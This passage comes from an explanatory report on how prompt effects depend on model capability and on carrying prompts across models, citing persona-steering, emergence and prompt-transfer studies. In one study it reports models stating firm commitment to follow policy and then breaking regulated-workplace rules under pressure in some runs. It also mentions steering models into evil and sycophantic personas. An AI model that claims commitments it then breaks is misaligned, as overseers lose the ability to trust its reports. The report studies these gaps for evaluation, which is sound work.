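Asking for a degree of a persona barely worked in any of the six models. The researchers told each model how strongly to follow the persona, on a scale up to 2 or 10, and the persona score changed by at most 6.6 points between the lowest and highest settings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that prompts gave limited control over the intensity of an emotion, and the pattern was broadly the same in two 4-billion-parameter models and a 70-billion one. Serapio-García and colleagues had more success with graded levels, using detailed lists of adjectives. Their prompts also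 worked in free text. When four of the larger models wrote social media posts, the average rank correlation between the requested level of a trait and the level in the posts was 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. A bare number is probably a poor way to ask for intensity, and using a larger model may not fix that.

### What size does and does not predict

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports another case in which a smaller model scored higher than a larger one. When prompted to adopt evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, Llama-3.2-3B scored 91.5 on average, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one by about 20 points, though part of that difference could come from a higher starting level, as with LFM2.5. The gap between the two larger models seems reliable, since *DIAL* reports average scores of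 97.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 80.3 for Qwen2.5-7B on the same three personas.

Size does help within a model family. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested models on a set of IFEval's format instructions. Gemma-2-2B followed them 66.8% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 85.7%. Without the instructions, either model's output met the format requirements about 11% of the time. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, followed the instructions 61.8% of the time, less often than the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

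Parameter count is a reasonable guide when choosing between models that the same developer trained in the same way at about the same time, but a poor one across developers and years, because the training differs so much. A claim that a prompt "needs a 20B model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which 20B model it refers to and when that model was trained.

There may still be a model size below which prompting rarely works, but these experiments can't show what it is because they include only three models with under a billion parameters. Two are versions of GPT-2 that were not tuned to follow instructions, and the third is the 810-million-parameter model of Ganguli and colleagues, which was trained in 2023 or earlier.

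### Is the floor a step or a slope?

Ganguli and colleagues wrote of an ability that "emerges", which suggests a sudden change from no control below some model size to control above it. Researchers had reported many such jumps in language models, on tasks from arithmetic to translation. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps usually come from how people score the task.

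Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the prompt-level pass rate. Suppose the chance of getting each piece of an answer right improves smoothly as models grow. If the scorer requires every piece to be right, the score stays near zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply. Ten independent constraints in one prompt have the same effect:

| Success on each constraint | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
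|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

A family of models that improves steadily from 50% to 90% on single constraints would go from 0.1% to 35% on the whole prompt. Someone who saw only the whole-prompt scores might conclude that the smaller models can't follow instructions at all.

Testing on too few prompts makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on 100 prompts about nine times out of ten. Large gaps between model sizes have the same effect. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement between the last two would look like a single jump.

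They tested the idea on those models with multiplication and addition. When they counted only exact answers as correct, performance on four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs instead, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

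One reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task, not only on the mathematics of the score. If a program rejects any response that breaks a rule, a model that follows nine rules out of ten is useless to it. For someone deploying the model this way, the jump from 0.1% to 35% is real, though 35% would still be far too low. Schaeffer and colleagues are still right that the jump was predictable from the single-constraint scores.

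The second reply is that some jumps still appear when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on multiple-choice exams against the model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, even when it was measured by the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting each from a different random point. Their results fell into two separate groups, again on a continuous score. If that holds more widely, two models of the same size could end up on opposite sides of a capability threshold by chance.

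Schaeffer and colleagues also relied on an "emergence score" that can miss obvious jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which produces an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count as emergence. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

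Most of this debate concerns tasks such as arithmetic and exams. There is less evidence about instructions, and it is mixed. The shift in personality scores is a continuous measure, and even the weakest model showed some shift, which suggests a gradual increase. Winogender's correlation is also continuous, but the plain request had no visible effect below 22 billion parameters. So few model sizes were tested that this change could be sudden or gradual but fairly steep.

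In practice, a tester should expect a slope for any single rule and something closer to a step for a long list of rules that must all hold. The required effect then decides where on the curve the floor lies. If the requirement is that half of single constraints are met, the floor is at 50% in the table above. If 30% of responses must meet all ten, the floor is at about 89%. (Real constraints are rarely independent, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.)

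### When larger models did worse

A model above the floor isn't guaranteed to respond to the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), Jang and colleagues negated the prompts for nine datasets, so that the model had to give a wrong answer instead of a right one. Larger versions of OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT did worse on these prompts than smaller ones.

This result can be explained more simply by models of every size ignoring the negation than by larger models being less obedient. Averaged over the original and the negated prompts, the models scored about 50%, which is what a model would get if it ignored the negation. Suppose a small model answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly and a large one 80%, and both ignore the word "incorrect". On the negated prompts, they score 40% and 20%. The large model appears less compliant by 20 points, but each model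 gives wrong answers exactly as often with the negated instruction as with the original. The instruction effect is therefore zero for both, which puts both below the floor, and only their baselines differ.

The decline didn't hold for every model. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues studied questions that contain a negation and found that performance could fall with size, fall and then rise, or simply rise. With stronger model families and better prompting methods, the trend moved from falling towards rising. They split the task into answering the question and understanding the negation. If question answering improves first, scores will fall until the model starts to take account of the negation, and then recover. By 2024, larger models in most families were better than smaller ones at picking a wrong answer on request.

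A tester who tried only the two smallest models in such a family would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. It's worth testing at least one model well above the suspected minimum capability, and measuring the prompt's effect instead of the pass rate.

### How to locate a floor

The first step, before running anything, is to write down the exact prompt, the behaviour, how a program or judge will recognise it, and the smallest effect worth having. The next is to choose four or more models covering a wide range of ability, from one family if possible, so that training differs less between them.

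1. **Measure the baseline.** Run every model on the same tasks without the instruction. LFM2.5-1.2B, for example, scored 78 out of 100 for optimism without being asked, so no prompt could add more than 22 points. A required effect of 50 points would put every such model "below the floor" for reasons unrelated to ability. For behaviours that the prompt should reduce, check that there is something to reduce.
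2. **Test comprehension.** Show the model two responses and ask which one follows the instruction, in both orders. If it can't tell, try a more explicit wording before blaming the model's size.
3. **Test one rule alone.** This gives the most favourable estimate. Where the behaviour has an opposite, ask for that too, since a model that moves in both directions is unlikely to be reacting to the mere presence of extra text. Count refusals separately.
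4. **Add the other rules.** Build up to the full prompt a few rules at a time, and record both the constraint-level and the prompt-level pass rate. Check coherence as well.
5. **Plot the effect against ability.** The floor lies between the last model that falls short of the required effect and the first that reaches it.

With 200 independent responses in each condition, the 95% interval for an effect is at most about ±10 points, which is narrow enough to show whether most models meet a 50-point requirement. Models whose interval includes the requirement need more responses.

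Suppose a deployer wants a cooking assistant to end each reply with a question, and needs an effect of at least 50 points. Four models from one family give these results:

| Ability score | Baseline | Rule alone | With four other rules | Effect alone | Effect with other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 15 | 5 |
| 55 | 5% | 50% | 25% | 45 | 20 |
| 70 | 10% | 80% | 50% | 70 | 40 |
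| 85 | 10% | 95% | 80% | 85 | 70 |

The minimum capability is between 55 and 70 when the prompt contains only the one rule, and between 70 and 85 when it also contains the other four. A deployer with the third model could keep it by shortening the prompt, but one who needs all five rules should use the fourth model.

The test used to score a model's ability should match the behaviour being studied. IFBench is a sensible choice for a rule about format. A test in which a judge applies criteria about tone would be better for a persona, and a test with many constraints would be better for a long system prompt. The ability score must come from different prompts than the ones used to measure the effect, or the plot will partly compare a measurement with itself.

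Across the six models in *DIAL*, the persona effect has a rank correlation of about −0.1 with the number of parameters and 0.6 with the prompted IFEval score. Six models are too few to establish either figure, but instruction-following scores look like a better guide to the persona effect than size, even though IFEval is a poor match for personas. A test that matches the behaviour more closely might do better still, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a wide range of behaviours.

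## Moving a prompt from one model to another

Deployers often replace models, either because a newer one is cheaper or better, or because the provider withdraws the old one. They usually keep the prompt. Prompt transfer means using a prompt written for one model on another and getting the same change in behaviour.

### What counts as a successful transfer

Suppose a system prompt tells a cooking assistant to answer in at most three sentences. Model A does so in 20% of replies without that instruction and in 90% with it. The deployer then moves the prompt to model C, which also scores 90% with the instruction but scores 85% without it. The instruction effect has therefore fallen from 70 percentage points to 5.

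A deployer who only wants short answers can use C without worrying about this. The difference matters when the deployer wants something else, such as full-page answers, because C's score is no evidence that a prompt can change its behaviour. Testing a transfer therefore takes four measurements: each model with and without the instruction. The share of the effect that survives the move is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{effect}_{\text{new}}}{\text{effect}_{\text{old}}}$$

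For C this is 5/70, or 7%, although C could have gained at most 15 points. When the baselines differ this much, it's better to report all four rates and also test an opposite instruction, such as a minimum length.

Two models can also have similar average results while reacting differently to the same prompt on individual questions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models 400 questions about whether one text follows from another, and varied the system prompt. With more detailed system prompts, the models' answers became more alike, and the average squared correlation between two models' confidence in the answers rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But how far a new system prompt moved one model's confidence on a question explained only about 9% of the variation in how far it moved another's. Averages would hide these differences, so it's worth comparing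 the two models' results request by request.

### Why a capable model may respond differently

A prompt can fail on a new model because the model is below the capability floor, but it can also fail on a model well above it.

One reason a prompt may work less well on another model is that models have different defaults. GPT-5 gives unrequested advice to upset users more readily than GPT-4.1 does, although it stops when told to. A support prompt written for GPT-4.1 didn't need to mention advice, so it would probably work less well on GPT-5. Adding a sentence that tells GPT-5 not to give unrequested advice might fix this.

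Models may also fail the same task at different steps. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested models on tasks that require calling software tools. In one task, the model had to put together a purchase under several constraints and submit the decision with a particular tool. Five models each failed all five attempts. The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must call the submission tool. With this change, Ministral-3 8B succeeded in all five attempts, while Gemma4 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still failed all of theirs.

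The logs show the reason for the difference. Ministral had been making the right tool calls all along but then wrote its decision as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The other four went wrong before they had anything to submit. Five attempts at one task is a small test, but a change from no successes to five is unlikely to be chance.

GPT-5 and Gemma4 26B both passed about 60% of the benchmark's tasks, so their overall scores didn't show that they needed different prompts. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5 mostly gave up early or made a plan without carrying it out (63% of runs). Gemma more often ran out of steps (41%) or called tools that don't exist (36%). A prompt that stopped models from giving up would address most of GPT-5's failures but only about a quarter of Gemma's.

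Models also differ in how they react to format, such as the layout of a prompt or the order of its examples. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) summarises earlier findings that a format's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another, and that the best templates may not carry over even within a model family. Vera Zúñiga's own experiment involves no task. It starts six small models on random text and has each one repeatedly pick its most likely next token. Putting the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the random text made two models far more likely to get stuck on a single token and four far less likely. The measure works only when a model sees very short fragments of text, so this is weak evidence about real prompts, but it suggests that models' different reactions to format aren't only due to how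 they perform tasks.

### One persona on three models

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of moving a prompt between capable models, in which an operator loads the same persona and memory onto a different model. The persona described a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" with four principles, including that rules are non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners.

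The test cases came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields. Kang and colleagues used 96 cases, each with several options of which at least one complies with the rules. Every run had three turns:

1. The model said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. It received the case and chose an option. Some cases already contained pressure, such as urgency or a manager's demand.
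3. The user challenged the choice, and the model made its final decision.

A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment in the first turn from 1 to 5 and decided whether each choice complied.

Each of the three models was tested in four conditions: with the persona and memory, with the same material again in a fresh session, without the persona and memory, and with an added note. The note told the model that its "backend infrastructure" had changed but its identity and values had not. With five runs per case, that makes $3 \times 4 \times 96 \times 5 = 5{,}760$ runs. The fresh session shows how much change to expect when the model stays the same, and those differences were all below one point.

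The table gives the share of final decisions that complied.

| Model | With persona and memory | Without | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | 91.2% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | about 93% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | about 94% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

Kang and colleagues define drift as the difference between two models' scores when both have the persona and memory. Drift was 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma (interval 0.7 to 6.2), 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek (0.1 to 5.3), and 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek (−1.8 to 3.5). They conclude that only some pairs of models preserve an agent's identity. The 2.5-point result is fragile, since its interval barely excludes zero and they did not correct for testing several pairs.

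GLM and DeepSeek are the pair that passed, but the persona and memory had no clear effect on either model. Their scores match because both already complied about 93% to 94% of the time, so the match is not evidence that the persona carried over. Only Gemma clearly responded, going from the lowest score without the persona to the highest with it. The effect on Gemma was 6 points larger than the effect on GLM, a difference nearly twice the drift between the two models.

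All three models complied in over 90% of cases without the persona, partly because PACT's own prompt, which was always present, already gave them a role and the rules. The models could clearly do the task, so a floor effect did not limit this test of transfer. But they had little room to improve, and GLM could have gained at most about 6 points. Harder cases might have revealed larger effects or larger differences between the models.

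Asking the models about their intentions was useless as a check. In every run, including those without the persona, the judge rated the stated commitment at 4 or 5, and the averages with the persona were between 4.90 and 4.98. But after making that commitment, GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. An operator who vetted a new model by asking whether it would follow policy would have approved all three. A question about a specific rule might have distinguished them better, but the researchers didn't try one.

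The note about the changed backend made no clear difference to any model (+1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek).

### Changing models in the middle of a conversation

That study used the same fixed persona text for every model. In a live product, the new model's prompt may also include replies that the old model wrote earlier in the conversation.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching models partway through a conversation. It used 200 three-turn conversations from Multi-IF, in which each turn adds constraints. One model wrote the first two replies and another wrote the third, and the results were compared with a baseline in which the second model wrote all three. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change from the baseline,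 while about four would be expected by chance.

The largest gain was 13 points, for GPT-5-nano after two replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss was 8 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 after two replies from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues think the last model tends to continue whatever pattern the earlier replies set, whether or not it meets the constraints. They say the score also reflects how well the first model met the early constraints, which may explain part of the effect. A deployer who plans to switch models during conversations should test the new one on saved conversations as well as fresh ones.

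### Prompts that a program has optimised

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program tries many versions of a prompt and keeps those that score best on example tasks. These studies measure task accuracy, so they test whether a prompt remains useful and only indirectly whether a model obeys it, but they cover many more pairs of models than Kang and colleagues could.

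Chlenski and colleagues optimised a system prompt separately for each of their eleven models and then ran every prompt on every model. The average change in accuracy across this 11-by-11 matrix was −1.4 points. Good transfer from one model to another did not necessarily mean good transfer in the other direction. With 400 questions, chance can shift a single cell by several points, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

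Results on chess puzzles were more encouraging. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the best optimised prompt from each of seven models on seven others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

How much a prompt helped the model it was written for poorly predicted how much it helped other models. The prompt written for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak player that can only choose from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a higher score than any of the optimisers achieved by working on DeepSeek directly.

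Many of these changes are tiny, though. Jev's smallest improvement was 0.18 points, or one puzzle out of 559. The pairs also aren't independent, because all seven prompts tried on a model share the same baseline, and a baseline that was low by chance would make all seven look helpful. The researchers picked each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to test transfer, which probably favours the prompts somewhat.

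*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) also reports successful transfer, for models that answer questions about images. The researchers optimised prompts on three models and moved them unchanged to Qwen3.5-4B, where they scored 71.5% to 73.1%. All three beat a prompt that a rival method had optimised on Qwen3.5-4B itself, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The best prompt, at 75.0%, was the one that the researchers' own method had optimised on that model.

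It isn't clear whether prompts move better from large models to small ones or the reverse. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that machine-optimised prompts moved very well from larger to smaller models of the Pythia family and less well from smaller to larger. Lesort and colleagues cite work that found the opposite, and in Jev's case a weak model's prompt helped a stronger one.

One result at first looks like direct evidence of a capability floor. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gave those prompts to a smaller and a larger Gemini model. The task was to find the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket-matching problem.

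| Model | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (smaller) | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 63.0% | 91.0% | 28 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (larger) | 72.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 points |

Sayana and colleagues suggest that Flash-Lite gained so little because it is below a "capability floor" and can't carry out the detailed procedure in the prompt. That may be true, but Pro, the stronger model, also gained little and scored 11 points below Flash with the same prompt. A floor can't explain Pro's results, whereas a prompt fitted closely to Flash would explain both small gains. The test also had fewer than 50 questions, so Flash-Lite's 5-point gain is only about two answers. To tell the explanations apart, one could optimise a prompt on Flash-Lite itself. If Flash-Lite still gained almost nothing, a floor would be more likely.

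### Shortened prompts

Deployers often trim prompts to save money, and a trimmed prompt may no longer work on other models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) took a prompt with worked examples that taught a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A program deleted pieces of the examples and kept each deletion only if the model's formulas for two test requests stayed the same. On average it removed 65% of the text. The researchers did this for six models and then ran each shortened prompt on the other five.

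At a temperature of zero, the two longest of the shortened prompts worked best on other models. Gemma-2-9B's version, at about 90 tokens, reproduced 97% of the expected output, and Mistral-Small-24B's, at about 153 tokens, reproduced 89%. A 29-token version was enough for Llama-3.3-70B, but it reproduced only 43% or 49% on other models (the paper gives both figures). Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token version produced no valid output on any other model.

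Length doesn't fully explain the result, since a 90-token prompt beat a 153-token one and a 29-token prompt beat a 63-token one. The result also rests on two test requests. The likely mechanism is that one model may rely on text that another can do without, so it is safer to move the full prompt first and then shorten it on the new model.

Something similar may apply to an agent's stored memory. Kang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories with a fixed structure still worked after a change of model. In the same experiment, moving compressed notes in ordinary language raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model the notes came from and which one received them.

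### Rewriting the prompt for the new model

If a prompt doesn't transfer, a deployer can optimise a new one from scratch, but must repeat the work for every task and every model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure to transfer "model drifting" and proposes translating the old prompt instead.

Wang and colleagues' method begins with a small set of practice tasks. For each task, it searches for a good prompt for the old model and another for the new one. From these pairs, it learns how a prompt for the old model has to change to suit the new one. For a new task, it applies the same kinds of change to the existing prompt, without another search. They report that this improved accuracy on the new model, both for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

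Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has carried over. With a translated prompt, the new model could solve more tasks and still ignore a rule about tone that the old model followed, so the prompt needs to be tested with and without the instruction, like any other prompt.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* tested automatic prompt translation on a large set of tasks that require structured output. The translated prompts matched those of human experts with 97% less manual revision. In these tests, instructions about meaning moved reliably between models, but provider-specific formatting and instructions that enforce an output schema needed adapting. Those parts are a sensible place to start when revising a prompt by hand.

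### A worked transfer test

Return to the assistant that should answer in at most three sentences. The deployer wants to move from model A to model B and needs an effect of at least 50 points. They run 200 cooking questions through each model with and without the line, keeping everything else in the prompt the same. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Without the line | With the line | Effect | 95% interval |
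|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 70 points | ±7 |
| B | 25% | 40% | 15 points | ±9 |

The line has an effect on B, since the interval for B's gain, 6 to 24 points, excludes zero. But B gains only 15 points, 21% of A's 70. The difference is 55 points, plus or minus 11. B could have gained up to 75 points, so lack of room can't explain the difference.

A sample of 200 is plenty to detect a loss this large, but it is too small to show that two models respond almost equally. Narrowing the interval for the difference from ±11 points to ±5 would take about 1,000 trials per condition.

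The easiest explanation to rule out is that the line never reached B as intended. The deployer should read the exact text that B receives, in case the chat template has changed the line, and check whether B's replies are being cut off or failing for some unrelated reason.

If the text is fine, the next step is to find out whether B is unable to follow the rule or is following a habit instead. The two explanations predict different results:

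| Follow-up test | B is below the floor | A default competes with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 120 failed replies | Mostly four or five sentences | Mostly long answers with headings and tips |
| Show B two replies and ask which one obeys the rule | Right little more than half the time | Right almost every time |
| Repeat the rule after the user's question | Compliance goes from 40% to 43% | Compliance goes from 40% to 85% |
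| Ask for exactly one sentence | Compliance rises sharply | Compliance stays low |
| Try a larger model from the same family | Compliance rises sharply | The same long answers may persist |

The reminder is probably the most useful of these tests, because it leaves the task exactly as hard as before. If compliance jumps to 85%, B could follow the rule all along. In a long prompt, the jump could also mean that B had lost track of the rule, but the fix would be the same. Comparing two replies is more useful when B fails the test, since a model that passes may still be unable to follow the rule.

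Real results will often be mixed. If the reminder raises compliance to only 60% and most of the remaining failures are four sentences long, B probably has both problems.

More forceful wording is unlikely to help with a floor. The deployer can make the rule easier, for instance by asking for one sentence, or remove other rules that make it harder to follow. They can also have B write a normal answer and then shorten it with a second request, or have a program count the sentences and send long replies back. If none of that is enough, they need a more capable model.

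If B's default style competes with the instruction, the deployer can keep the reminder at the end of the context, add an example of a good short reply, and rule out specific habits ("no headings, tips or offers of further help"). The deployer can also remove anything in the old prompt that encourages long answers, such as a request to be thorough that only A needed. A strong correction can make B leave out necessary information, so the test should include questions that three sentences can't safely answer, such as how to can beans at home, and check that B still gives the essential warnings.

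If the failed replies fit neither pattern, a single step may be the cause, as it was for Ministral, and one sentence about that step may fix the problem. The deployer should repeat the test on new questions with and without any fix, since the wording that did best on the first 200 may have done so partly by luck.
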